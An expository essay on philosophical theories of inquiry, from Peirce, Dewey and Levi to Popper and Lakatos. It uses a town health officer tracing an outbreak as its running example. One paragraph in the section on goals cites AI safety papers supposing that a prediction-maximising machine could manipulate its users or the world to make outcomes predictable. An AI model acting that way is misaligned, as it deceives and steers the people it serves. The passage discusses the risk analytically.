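# Philosophical Accounts of Inquiry as a Goal-Directed Practice

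## The parts of an inquiry and the basic terms

Inquiry is the activity of trying to answer a question that the inquirer has not yet settled. A detective on a case inquires, and so does a chemist with an unknown sample or a person hunting for lost keys. Arianna Falbo's *The Zetetic* traces the inquiry-centred approach to knowledge back at least to the Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity, who suspended judgement on all matters and went on inquiring. Inquiry is also central to Plato's *Meno*, where Meno challenges Socrates to explain how anyone can inquire into virtue without already knowing what it is. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, have since concentrated mostly on how inquiries end, asking when a belief is justified and when it counts as knowledge. Others studied the rest of the process. The American pragmatists asked what starts an inquiry. Critical rationalists,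 who follow Karl Popper, studied how problems direct science. Logicians worked out how one question leads to another, and decision theorists worked out how to estimate the value of an experiment before anyone runs it. In roughly the last decade, epistemologists have returned to the whole process in a field called zetetic epistemology, from a Greek word for proceeding by inquiry.

Jane Friedman (2020), in *Zetetic Epistemology*, gives an everyday example of inquiry. While walking by the water, she wonders why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.", and walks on. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it, so she looks up the letters. They stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship, and she decides against using them because her boat is a canoe. Friedman distinguishes three moments in such an inquiry, when a person opens a question, begins actively to investigate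 it, and settles it. People open many questions that they never investigate, and they can also settle a question by coming to believe a false answer.

Philosophers disagree about where in this course inquiry begins. Jane Friedman leaves open whether bare curiosity is enough. Luis Rosa, in *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, holds that inquiry is a goal-directed activity and therefore not an attitude. Daniel Friedman (2025), in *Intentions and Inquiry*, holds that inquiry begins when someone intends to answer a question and acts on that intention. On Rosa's and Daniel Friedman's views, the week of idle wondering about boats was not yet inquiry. Nor was it inquiry under the definition above, which requires an inquirer to be doing something to get an answer.

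Suppose forty people in a small town fall ill within a week. The town's health officer hears that several of them live near the same well, and asks whether the well is the source of the illness. She can send a water sample to a laboratory, go door to door asking the sick where they get their drinking water, or close the well for a while and watch for new cases. If she closes it, two hundred households will have to get their water from the river.

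### Questions and answers

Logicians distinguish the interrogative sentence, the question it expresses, and the act of asking it. "Is the well the source?" and "Did the illness come from the well?" are different sentences that express the same question, and the officer can consider that question without asking anyone.

A direct answer is a statement, true or false, that gives just enough to answer a question. Cross and Roelofsen (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, take the wording from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, for whom a direct answer "completely, but just completely, answers the question". In their example, the question is who was President of the USA in 1978. "Jimmy Carter was the President" and "Gerald Ford was the President" are both direct answers, although only the first is true. "Someone over three inches tall was the President" is also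 true, but most theorists would not count it as an answer at all. The officer's question has two direct answers, that the well is the source and that it is not.

What counts as just enough can depend on what the asker wants. Wiśniewski (2015), in *Semantics of Questions*, considers "Who likes Mary?", which can be a request for at least one name or for the full list. "John likes Mary" is a direct answer to the first request but is not enough for the second. Similarly, the officer who asks "Who drank from the well?" needs only one name if she wants somebody to interview, but needs them all if she wants to compare the drinkers with the sick. So an asker's purpose can help determine which question a sentence expresses, before any inquiry has begun. Logicians also dispute whether every question has a definite set of direct answers, and "direct answer" is best taken as a technical term that each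 theory must define.

A presupposition of a question is whatever must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. "Which of the town's wells made these people ill?" presupposes that one of the wells did. If the cause was spoiled grain, every direct answer is false, and the useful reply is a corrective answer, which denies the presupposition, such as "None of them; it was the grain." Yes-or-no questions can have presuppositions too. Cross and Roelofsen point out that "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. The officer's own question presupposes that there is an illness to trace, and it would have no true direct answer if her forty patients all had unrelated complaints.

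The question that an inquiry is meant to answer is its main question. An auxiliary question is a smaller one that the inquirer asks because its answer helps to answer the main one. Wiśniewski (2004), in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*, works through a simple pattern that fits the town. Say the officer already accepts that the well is the source if and only if its water carried the disease and the sick had been drinking it. She can then ask whether the water carried the disease. A "no" answers the main question at once, in the negative. A "yes" leaves it open, and she goes on to ask whether the sick had been drinking the water; another "yes" makes the well the source, and a "no" clears it. Neither auxiliary question mentions the source of the illness, yet between them they decide the matter. (Logicians have exact conditions for when one question leads validly to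 another.)

### Belief by degrees

Real evidence seldom settles a question for the officer, so she needs a way of being partly convinced. Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and represents each degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 to 1. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should sum to 1. Her credences before she gets a piece of evidence are her prior, and her credences after taking it into account are her posterior.

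Suppose the officer has a credence of 0.40 that the well is the source, and sends a water sample to the laboratory. If the well is the source, she expects a positive result with a probability of only 0.75, since the contamination may have washed out by now. If the well is not the source, she expects a positive result with probability 0.25, because the water can be dirty without having made these people ill. Multiplying her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of each result given that hypothesis yields her credence in each of the four combinations of hypothesis and result.

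| Possibility | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well is the source, test positive | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Well is the source, test negative | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Well is not the source, test positive | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Well is not the source, test negative | 0.45 | 0 | 0.82 |

*Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes updating in two main steps. The officer sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. A positive result leaves 0.30 and 0.15, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each by 0.45 gives about 0.67 and 0.33. The first possibility is still twice as probable as the second, as it should be, because the result fits both equally.

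Bayes' rule is the same calculation in one line. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Here it comes to 0.75 × 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.67. A negative result would have brought her down to 0.18.

The outcome depends on the prior as well as the test. A colleague who started at 0.10 and trusted the laboratory just as much would arrive at 0.25 after the same positive result. Bayesians disagree about whether one of the two has made a mistake. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which roughly means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

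On the approach that Lin describes, a true statement has the value 1 and a false one the value 0, and a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the statement's value. The positive test has made the officer's credence more accurate if the well is the source, but less accurate if it is not, even though she reasoned correctly.

Jane Friedman complains that epistemologists have said much about evidence that simply turns up and much less about evidence that people go out and get. She borrows a comparison from the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel, who likened observation to listening to a tale and experiment to cross-examining a witness. Herschel thought the difference was one of degree, but a cross-examiner still has to decide what to ask next. Bayes' rule, which applies once a result is in, does not by itself determine what that should be.

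### What a goal can be about

Something is goal-directed if it favours some outcomes over others and chooses what to do accordingly. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation LawZero, gives the example of a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. Gravity has no such preference, since it pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree. The paper also describes a program that sorts items into classes. If the program is trained only to fit the observations, it has no goal in this sense, but if its makers give errors about one class double weight, it has a preference. Similarly, a technician in the town's laboratory who leans towards "contaminated", because missing a bad well would be worse than a false alarm, has a preference that a technician who reports the readings as they come does not.

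Having goals is separate from having the means to pursue them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on goals, intelligence and the range of actions open to the agent. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but unable to act on the world.

It is harder to tell from outside whether something has a goal than to define "goal". One approach attributes goals wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour, and another looks for the mechanism that produces the behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. So two careful observers may agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. This is less of a problem with the health officer, who can at least tell us what she wants,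 than with a machine.

Goals in an inquiry can concern three things, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. A goal may concern what happens in the world, as when the officer wants people to stop falling ill. It may concern which question gets answered, as when she wants to find out whether the well is the source. Or it may concern how accurate the answer is, as when she wants her credence to be close to the truth, whatever the truth is.

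A person can easily have one of these goals without the others. An officer who cared only about the town's health might close the well, burn the grain and boil all the milk on the same day. This would stop the illness, but nobody would learn where it came from. A historian studying the case a century later wants to know the source but has no one left to save. A forecaster whom the town pays for accuracy may not care about the patients or the source of their illness, and would be just as willing to predict the harvest.

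Philosophers who ask what inquiry aims at mostly argue about the goals of the historian and the forecaster. Daniel Friedman bases his account on an intention to answer a question. According to Falbo, Christoph Kelp holds that knowledge is the built-in aim of inquiry, as checkmate is of chess. In *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, Beddor (2024) objects that this view is hard to reconcile with the plausible thought that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them. He proposes that inquiry aims instead at making one's credences as good as possible epistemically. An officer who knows that the well is the source, but is not certain of it, would then still have a goal in inquiring further.

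A goal about accuracy can give a forecaster a reason to change the events she predicts. If she has said that the well will probably close by Friday, she can improve her score by going out on Thursday night and closing it. If she may pick her own questions, she can stick to easy ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the same concern about a machine whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors. Such a machine has an incentive to make the future more predictable and to manipulate its users into asking questions with predictable answers. A forecaster who reports the probability that her evidence supports, without considering her future score, has no such reason to interfere.

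Two terms for machines build on this difference. A predictor gives probabilities for statements without choosing those probabilities for their effects. An oracle only answers the questions put to it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction, between honestly forecasting what will follow from an action and issuing forecasts to bring something about. By these definitions, an oracle, unlike a predictor, might still slant its answers to suit some purpose. Logicians of inquiry also use "Oracle" more loosely, for any outside source that answers an inquirer's questions, which includes the town's laboratory.

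### The working parts

The officer's inquiry has eight parts that one can examine separately, asking of each whether it needs a goal, and whose.

- A start: something moves her to ask in the first place, here a week with far too many sick people in it.
- A problem: she has to turn a general alarm into something definite enough to work on.
- A sequence of questions, running from the state of the water to the habits of the people who drink it.
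- A standard of relevance, by which it matters where the sick drink and does not matter what they paid for their shoes.
- A choice of experiment: the water sample, the door-to-door visits or the closed well.
- A measure of gain, so that she can compare what each of those would teach her, or save the town.
- Rules for going on or stopping, since a credence of 0.67 may or may not be enough to send two hundred households to the river.
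- An inquirer, with her own character and commitments.

Two questions apply to all eight. The first is whether one can separate asking from answering. The officer decides what to send to the laboratory and the technicians report what they find, but these tasks overlap. She was already thinking about answers when she chose the water sample, because she chose it for what its possible results would do to her credences. And the technicians may be unable to interpret a faint reading without asking something themselves, such as whether it rained before she took the sample.

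The other question is whether choosing experiments requires goals that a predictor lacks. Fornasiere and colleagues accept such a limit in the system they are designing. Given two theories that fit all past observations equally well, it would average over both rather than look for an experiment to decide between them. The officer does want such an experiment, and that looks like a goal about a question. But this goal may not stay confined to the question, because experiments are also actions. If she closes the well for a week to see whether new cases stop, she tests her hypothesis but may also end the outbreak, and two hundred households have to carry water in the meantime.

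## How doubt and problematic situations start an inquiry

The American pragmatists, who explained ideas by the difference they make to what people do, built their theories of inquiry around interruptions to what people take for granted. For example, a health officer might first ask whether the town's wells are safe after forty people fall ill in a week. Charles Sanders Peirce took the interruption to be a doubt in the inquirer's mind, while John Dewey, a generation later, took it to be trouble in the surrounding situation.

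### Doubt as an irritation

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), describes a belief as a habit that makes a person ready to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. An officer who believes that the well is clean will drink from it when she is thirsty. Peirce's own example is the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed that obedience would earn them everlasting happiness. They would not have gone if they had doubted this.

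Doubt gives no such guidance, and it is unpleasant. Peirce compares it to the irritation of a nerve, which sets off a reflex. He uses "inquiry" for the struggle to get from doubt to belief, though he admits that the word is sometimes a poor fit. Since the struggle begins with doubt and ends when the doubt does, he concludes that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion".

Most people would object that they want a true opinion, not just a settled one, but Peirce answers that a firm belief satisfies them whether it is true or false. Saying that they want a belief they think is true adds nothing, because people think all their beliefs are true. Peirce is right about when people stop inquiring. An officer who wrongly blames the grain will stop looking just as surely as one who rightly blames the well. But people may have been seeking something other than the belief that makes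 them stop. Someone looking for her keys wants the keys, even though she stops looking when she believes she has found them.

Peirce's view counts against Descartes and other philosophers who recommend starting by questioning everything. Turning a statement into a question, or writing it down, does not start any struggle. That takes "a real and living doubt". The officer could write "Are there really forty sick people?" in her notebook, but she has visited them all, so the question would not change what she did next. If a colleague told her that half of them were faking, she would have a real doubt and something to find out. For the same reason, Peirce thinks that a proof only has to start from statements that nobody actually doubts, even if they are not absolutely certain.

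Poggiani argues in *Critical Reflection and Common-Sense Beliefs* that many philosophers apply a double standard when they hold that nobody can believe something just by deciding to, yet recommend doubting things by decision. Peirce did not infer that whatever people cannot doubt is true. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, though it may seem impossible for a whole to be no greater than one of its parts. Every whole number has its own double, and all the doubles are even.

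### Four ways to settle an opinion

Peirce asks why, if inquiry aims only at settled opinion, a person should not just pick an answer she likes and repeat it to herself. He responds by comparing four methods of settling opinion to see which can last.

Peirce calls the simplest way to settle doubt the method of tenacity. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. People who avoid challenges to their beliefs in this way may enjoy great peace of mind, and Peirce says he sees no objection if they succeed. He thinks they usually fail because they meet others who think differently, and it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

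The problem is then to settle opinion for a whole community, which the method of authority does by force. An institution teaches the correct doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise and punishes those who dissent. Peirce ranks this method far above tenacity and credits it with some of the grandest monuments. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and a few people will always notice that people in other countries and centuries have believed other things, and realise that they hold their own views only because of where they grew up.

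With the a priori method, people talk freely and settle on what seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Kepler preferred to match the spheres to the regular solids. Neither preference rested on observation, and Peirce thinks the method therefore makes inquiry a matter of taste, which follows fashion.

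All three methods make opinion depend on something other than the facts, and Peirce expects his readers to doubt any belief of theirs once they see that they came by it this way. They therefore need a method by which something outside human thinking fixes their beliefs, which he calls the method of science. It assumes that there are real things, independent of what anyone thinks about them, which affect people's senses in regular ways, so that anyone who investigates for long enough will come to the same conclusion. It is also the only one of the four methods that a person can apply wrongly. Someone using the method of tenacity cannot misapply it, because it requires only whatever he thinks he must do to protect his belief. With the method of science, the officer can take a bad water sample, and another investigator can show her that she did.

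Peirce admits that he cannot use the method of science to prove the assumption it rests on, that there are real things. But he replies that practising this method does not lead people to doubt it, whereas practising the other methods of settling opinion does. He also argues that anyone troubled by two conflicting opinions has already granted that there is something for an opinion to get right.

Christopher Hookway points out in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science* that much of this argument depends on how people happen to react to disagreement. Plenty of people meet dissenters every day and believe as firmly as before. Hookway suggests that Peirce was also making a different argument, about what people take for granted when they ask how they ought to reason. On that reading, the other three methods fail because they conflict with those assumptions, and the unease people feel when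 others disagree is only a symptom of that conflict. This is a better argument, but it applies only to people who have agreed to reason about the matter in question, which the man who avoids the newspaper has not done.

### Dewey's troubled situation

In his *Logic* (1938), Dewey defines inquiry as "the controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation" into one whose parts fit together, and he divides this process into steps.

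- An indeterminate situation: people are falling ill and her usual ways of coping no longer work. She does not know what is going on or what to do, and she does not yet have a question.
- A problem: she decides that the trouble calls for inquiry and looks for what is already fixed, such as the dates, the addresses of the sick and the positions of the wells. With these facts she can ask something definite: what do the sick have in common that their healthy neighbours do not?
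- A suggestion: looking at the addresses, she thinks of the well. The thought becomes a hypothesis when she starts to examine whether it could resolve the trouble.
- Reasoning: she works out what else to expect if the well is the source. Households that use it should have more illness than households that do not, and new cases should tail off some days after she closes it.
- An experiment: she closes the well.
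- A settled situation: the new cases stop, she judges that the well was the source, and the town gets its water from somewhere safe.

In *John Dewey's Logic of Science* (2012), Brown warns against reading Dewey's account of inquiry as a fixed sequence of steps. Observing, stating the problem, suggesting solutions, reasoning and experimenting go on together, and progress in one can force a change in another. For example, if a family with its own well falls ill, the officer may have to restate the problem. Dewey held that "a problem well-put is half-solved", but Brown adds that nobody can be sure a problem is perfectly put until it is solved.

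Dewey considers experiment essential because he takes an idea to be a forecast of what will happen if someone acts in a certain way. Collecting facts helps the officer form the idea, but she has to act on it to test it. Brown allows for borderline cases, such as an astronomer who can only point a telescope at the place where a hypothesis predicts something will appear.

Peirce's doubt could be entirely inside the officer's head. Dewey insists that "we are doubtful because the situation is inherently doubtful". By a situation he means a person and everything that bears on what she is doing, however distant or long past. The officer's situation includes the well, the patients, the laboratory and her medical training. It can be in disorder before she notices, and if she feels doubt when nothing is wrong, Dewey regards the doubt as a kind of illness. He places the trouble in the situation mainly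 because changing someone's state of mind is not enough to resolve it. Brown argues that if it were enough, experiments would be only one convenient way among others of changing what people believe.

Bertrand Russell objected in 1939 that a situation in this sense would have to include the whole universe, since everything is causally connected. Brown replies in *The Concept of "Situation" in John Dewey's Logic and Philosophy of Science* that relevance to an activity, not causal connection, determines what belongs to a situation. A distant planet exerts a tiny pull on a person typing, but has no bearing on the typing. This answers Russell only in part, because it is often hard to know what is relevant before an inquiry is over.

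A successful inquiry ends in a judgement that has what Dewey calls warranted assertibility. The officer is entitled to assert that the well was the source, and to rely on this in later inquiries, because she has tested the idea and it has resolved the trouble. Dewey preferred this term to "belief", which can mean a mere state of mind, and to "knowledge", which can suggest something that exists apart from any inquiry. A warrant can lapse. If the illness returns next summer with the well still closed, she will have to reopen the question.

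### Russell's charge about truth

Russell thought Dewey had replaced truth with satisfaction. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he imagines asking someone whether he had coffee with breakfast. Most people would try to remember. A follower of Dewey, Russell says, would first have to believe that he had drunk coffee, then believe that he had not, and see which belief had more satisfactory consequences. Russell also remarks that a bricklayer dealing with a heap of bricks fits Dewey's definition of inquiry exactly.

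Dewey had already answered earlier versions of the charge in *Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth* (1941). He complained that Russell had turned a doubtful situation into a private discomfort and then accused Dewey of identifying truth with the removal of that discomfort. Dewey meant the satisfaction of meeting the conditions set by the problem, and he held that an answer corresponds to the facts as a key fits a lock.

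Russell's coffee example therefore fails as an objection, because the question is about what happened at breakfast, and a belief does not meet its conditions by being pleasant. His bricklayer example is harder to dismiss. If the problem in the town is only that people are ill, then an officer who closes the well, burns the grain and boils the milk has solved it without learning where the illness came from. Dewey can reply that an inquiry has to end in a tested judgement, which the officer has not made. But then the officer must want an answer as well as a healthy town, and Dewey's definition does not mention that. Russell was also right that a warranted judgement can be false. Dewey never denied it, and he adopted Peirce's definition of truth as the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end.

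### A pill against doubt

Suppose a chemist offered the officer a pill that would firmly convince her that the grain was to blame. If settled opinion is the sole object of inquiry, she seems to have no reason to prefer testing the water to taking the pill.

Peirce has a good answer if she remembers taking the pill, because she would know that her belief had nothing to do with the facts and would begin to doubt it. He has no answer if the pill also erases that memory and she never meets anyone who disagrees. He has already said that he can find no objection to the tenacious man who succeeds, and taking this pill is a form of tenacity that always succeeds. At the end of the paper, he appeals instead to the reader's wish that "his opinions … coincide with the fact". That is a good reason to refuse the pill, but it looks much like the wish for true opinions that he had earlier called a fancy.

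The two passages can be reconciled if the wish for truth grows out of the wish for settlement. In *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's Method*, David Wiggins (2006) quotes Peirce's later description of his own paper, in which the idea of truth begins with wilful belief and develops gradually "under the action of experience". People start by wanting to be rid of doubt, and after repeated failure they learn to want beliefs that fit the facts. Poggiani holds that belief by its nature aims at stability, and that aiming at truth is a way of expressing that aim. But neither proposal gives the officer a reason to refuse a pill whose effects would last for ever.

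Dewey has a simpler answer. The pill would change the officer, but the well would go on making people ill.

### Science without belief

In an 1898 lecture in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Peirce said that belief "has no place in science at all". He meant full belief, a willingness to act on something in a crisis. He said that scientists only add a statement to the list of premises they propose to use, and are glad to drop it if it turns out to be false. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier recommendation of science as the best way of fixing belief.

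Hookway explains the claim by separating two questions that an applied scientist has to answer. One is whether a hypothesis has passed enough tests for researchers to stop testing it for now and use it in designing other experiments. The other is whether it has passed enough tests for people to risk something important by relying on it. A chemist might accept that the well was the source and plan her next experiment on that basis, while the officer might still hesitate to send two hundred households to the river.

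Peirce wanted to keep the two apart because he thought instinct and feeling always help produce full belief, so full belief is partly out of the scientist's control. Hookway finds the worry excessive. He imagines a microbiologist who invests his life savings in his own discovery and may no longer welcome evidence against it. But science is a joint effort, and colleagues who have not invested can still test his claims.

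*The Key to Peirce's View of the Role of Belief* (Migotti 2005) defends the no-belief claim, which it reports that both Hookway and the philosopher Cheryl Misak consider ill advised. Migotti distinguishes holding something true in a practical, committed way from holding it true in a theoretical, provisional way, and argues that Peirce excluded only the first from science. This makes the claim much more plausible, but it leaves a difficulty that Hookway raises about the 1877 paper. Peirce's inquirer wanted relief from doubt, which science may not give her in her lifetime, and the irritation of doubt alone would hardly keep anyone at such work. Hookway adds that choosing a life in science is itself a vital decision, so a scientist must fully believe at least that the work is worth doing.

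### Curiosity without trouble

Jane Friedman describes a walker who wonders why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S." and looks up the letters simply because she is curious. She is not in any difficulty, and no habit of hers has failed. Her inquiry is hard to explain if every inquiry starts with trouble.

Peirce met a case like this himself. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he describes waiting in a railway station, so bored that he compares the merits of trains that he never expects to take. He calls this feigned hesitancy and says that it plays a great part in scientific inquiry. That sits badly with his dismissal, only two months earlier, of questions that people merely put on paper. Perhaps the difference is that the bored traveller really does not know which route is better, whereas the philosopher who tries to doubt everything already has an opinion. (Epistemologists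 still dispute whether one may inquire into what one already believes.)

Dewey thought that a trained mind comes to enjoy doubt. Most people want to get rid of doubt as quickly as possible, but scientists look for problems. Brown notes that they also find problems in their own work, when a theory and an experiment do not fit together. This explains much research that has no practical purpose, but it also weakens the claim that inquiry starts with a troubled situation. If any gap in a person's knowledge can count as a troubled situation, the claim means little more than that people inquire when they want to know something.

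### Levi on deciding to change one's mind

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher who worked in the tradition of Peirce and Dewey, kept their idea that inquiry moves from doubt to belief but dropped Peirce's comparison of doubt to an irritated nerve. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and later books, he treats inquiry as a series of decisions about whether to change one's settled beliefs. On his account, a person needs no justification for the beliefs she already has and does not doubt, only for adding to them or giving some of them up.

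Adding a belief brings information, at the risk of error. Levi lets the inquirer weigh the two. She lists the possible answers and gives each a credence Q. She also gives each a number M, which measures how much information she would gain by ruling it out; these numbers, like the credences, sum to 1. Finally she chooses a degree of boldness q, between 0 and 1, which expresses how much risk of error she will accept for the sake of information. She then rejects an answer h if

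Q(h) < q × M(h),

and believes that the truth lies among the answers that remain.

After the positive water test, the officer's credence was 0.67 that the well was the source and 0.33 that it was not. Suppose she values the two answers equally, so that M is 0.5 for each. If she is as bold as possible, with q = 1, she rejects any answer with a credence below 0.5 and comes to believe that the well is the source. If she is more cautious, with q = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.25, so she can reject neither answer and has to go on inquiring. A negative test would have left her with a credence of 0.18 that the well was the source, low enough to reject that answer even with q = 0.5.

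Once she has added a belief, she treats it as certain and no longer regards its falsehood as a serious possibility, but she can still have reasons to give it up. New cases among people who never went near the well might contradict what she believes. She would then have to abandon something, preferably whatever loses her the least information. She might also suspend a belief to consider a promising rival theory fairly. In both cases she has a reason to open the question, which Peirce thought was missing from doubts that exist only on paper.

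Levi's approach also explains why the officer can refuse the pill, even if it would work perfectly and permanently. Before taking it, she has to judge the risk of error by her current credences, and the pill would not reduce that risk, though a water test might.

Peirce, Dewey and Levi all require an inquirer to have something at stake, but her interest in the result need not be practical. Peirce's inquirer wants to be free of doubt. Dewey's wants some activity to work again, and that activity may be theoretical, such as making a theory fit an experiment. Levi's wants to gain information and avoid error. She might be a historian with no practical use for an answer, but she must care whether she gets one. If she cared only about avoiding error, her q would be 0, and she would never reject an answer, however improbable. She could avoid every new error by adding no beliefs, so she would have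 no reason to open a question.

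## How problems and research programmes direct scientific work

Peirce, Dewey and Levi started with an individual inquirer, but scientists often take up a problem that somebody else stated years earlier. Karl Popper and the philosophers who developed or attacked his ideas studied where such problems come from and how they guide what scientists do next.

### Observation needs a problem

Popper (1962) once began a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He thought the instruction absurd, because observing involves selecting, and people select according to some interest or problem. A hungry animal sorts its surroundings into edible and inedible things, while a fleeing animal looks for escape routes and hiding places.

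Popper contrasted his searchlight theory of the mind with the bucket theory, on which perceptions enter through the senses and accumulate into knowledge. On the searchlight theory, people's expectations determine where they look, and an observation matters most when it upsets an expectation. The town's health officer noticed her forty cases because she had expected two or three. Such expectations may rest on earlier observations, but Popper thought those observations depended on still earlier expectations, going back to inborn ones such as a baby's expectation of being fed.

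Some discoveries began with data. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw 1981) gives the example of Johann Balmer, who found a formula for the spectrum of hydrogen with no theory to explain it. This counts against the view that a theory always comes first, but not against Popper's claim about problems, since Balmer was looking for a formula to fit particular spectral lines.

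### From one problem to the next

Popper summed up the growth of knowledge in a schema:

P1 → TT → EE → P2.

Someone starts with a problem (P1), proposes a tentative theory (TT), tries to eliminate its errors by criticism and experiment (EE), and ends up with a new problem (P2), often one that nobody could have stated at the start.

Mercury's orbit is a good example. The point at which the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly forward, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that their pull did not account for all of the movement (P1). Later measurements put the unexplained part at about 43 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier had already predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so he suggested that unseen matter, perhaps a planet, lay between Mercury and the Sun (TT). Astronomers named the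 planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but they never confirmed a sighting (EE). This left them with a deeper problem, whether Newton's law of gravitation was itself wrong (P2). In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds.

The cycle then began again with Einstein's theory. *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) recommends testing a new theory by deducing predictions from it, especially ones that contradict the current theory. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the Sun would bend about twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggested, and British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. The result favoured Einstein, but for Popper a theory that passes a test has only survived so far, and anyone who decides that it needs no more tests "retires from the game".

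Popper meant the comparison with a game seriously. He regarded the rules of scientific method as conventions, like the rules of chess, that people adopt to serve an aim chosen from several possible ones. His own aim was to keep every scientific statement open to refutation. So even in his account the cycle depends on a goal, though one that a whole community can share.

### Problems that nobody has

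In "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", a 1967 lecture, Popper argued that problems exist whether or not anyone cares about them. He distinguished three worlds. World 1 contains physical things, World 2 contains mental states, and World 3 contains the contents of thought, such as theories and arguments. Słomski explains in *Rola podmiotu w poznaniu w filozofii Karla R. Poppera* that Popper placed problems in World 3 alone, where human minds can become aware of them.

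Popper's best example is arithmetic. People invented the counting numbers, but they did not decide that some of them would be prime. The problem of whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes existed as soon as the numbers did, though nobody raised it until 1742. Popper thought that mathematicians discover such problems. He also imagined a computer printing tables of logarithms that nobody would ever read, and he counted those tables as knowledge.

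This is hard to reconcile with the lecture in Vienna. If people need an interest in order to observe, then a problem that interests nobody will not lead anyone to observe anything. There are also far too many such problems. The question of how many primes below a trillion contain exactly four sevens is as objective as the one about sums of primes, but hardly anyone wants to know the answer.

Popper can reply that a problem can exist without anyone taking it up. Mercury's orbit conflicted with Newton's theory before Le Verrier did his calculations, and would have done so even if nobody had cared about astronomy. This reply makes the two claims consistent, but it leaves World 3 with a smaller part in directing research, because people still have to choose among the problems it supplies.

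### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos thought that scientists seldom choose their problems one at a time, and that they were right to hold on to theories that had failed tests. Lakatos (1968) points out in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that Mercury's orbit did not lead astronomers to reject Newton's theory until Einstein offered them another.

Every test relies on several theories at once. Suppose a radio telescope records planets moving in a way that contradicts the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could give up that theory or decide that they have misunderstood how radio telescopes work. The result shows only that the theories involved cannot all be true.

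Lakatos therefore assesses whole series of theories, which he calls research programmes. The theories in a series share a hard core, a few central claims that the scientists have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, for example about the masses and positions of the planets, surrounds the core. The negative heuristic is the rule that scientists should keep the core and change the belt when a prediction fails. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt.

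Lakatos illustrates the negative heuristic with an invented story. A planet strays slightly from its predicted path, and a Newtonian suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on it. No telescope can find this second planet, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing, he can still question its instruments. He never blames the law of gravitation. Yet each suggestion leads him to look for something new, and any such discovery would be celebrated as a triumph for Newton's theory.

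The positive heuristic explains how scientists can find their next question without waiting for an anomaly. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like Sun. This model broke his own third law of motion, because a planet must pull on the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls on it, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, but left out the forces between them. Next he replaced the points with balls, since a point with mass would be infinitely dense. Lakatos says the mathematical difficulty of this step delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton went on to spinning balls and then to the pull of the planets on one another. He started to look anxiously at the observations only at this stage. Many fitted the model and many did not, and he moved on to planets that bulge.

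Newton knew from the start that his first model was false, and in what ways. Each simplification left a question he would have to return to. A student who joined such a programme could take her next question from these simplifications, without doubting the theory of gravity or noticing anything unexpected in the sky.

A programme can also show scientists how to deal with known anomalies. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. He knew that many measured weights were not, and blamed impure samples. His followers spent decades finding better ways to purify chemicals. Lakatos thinks this work would have been worth doing even if Prout had been entirely wrong.

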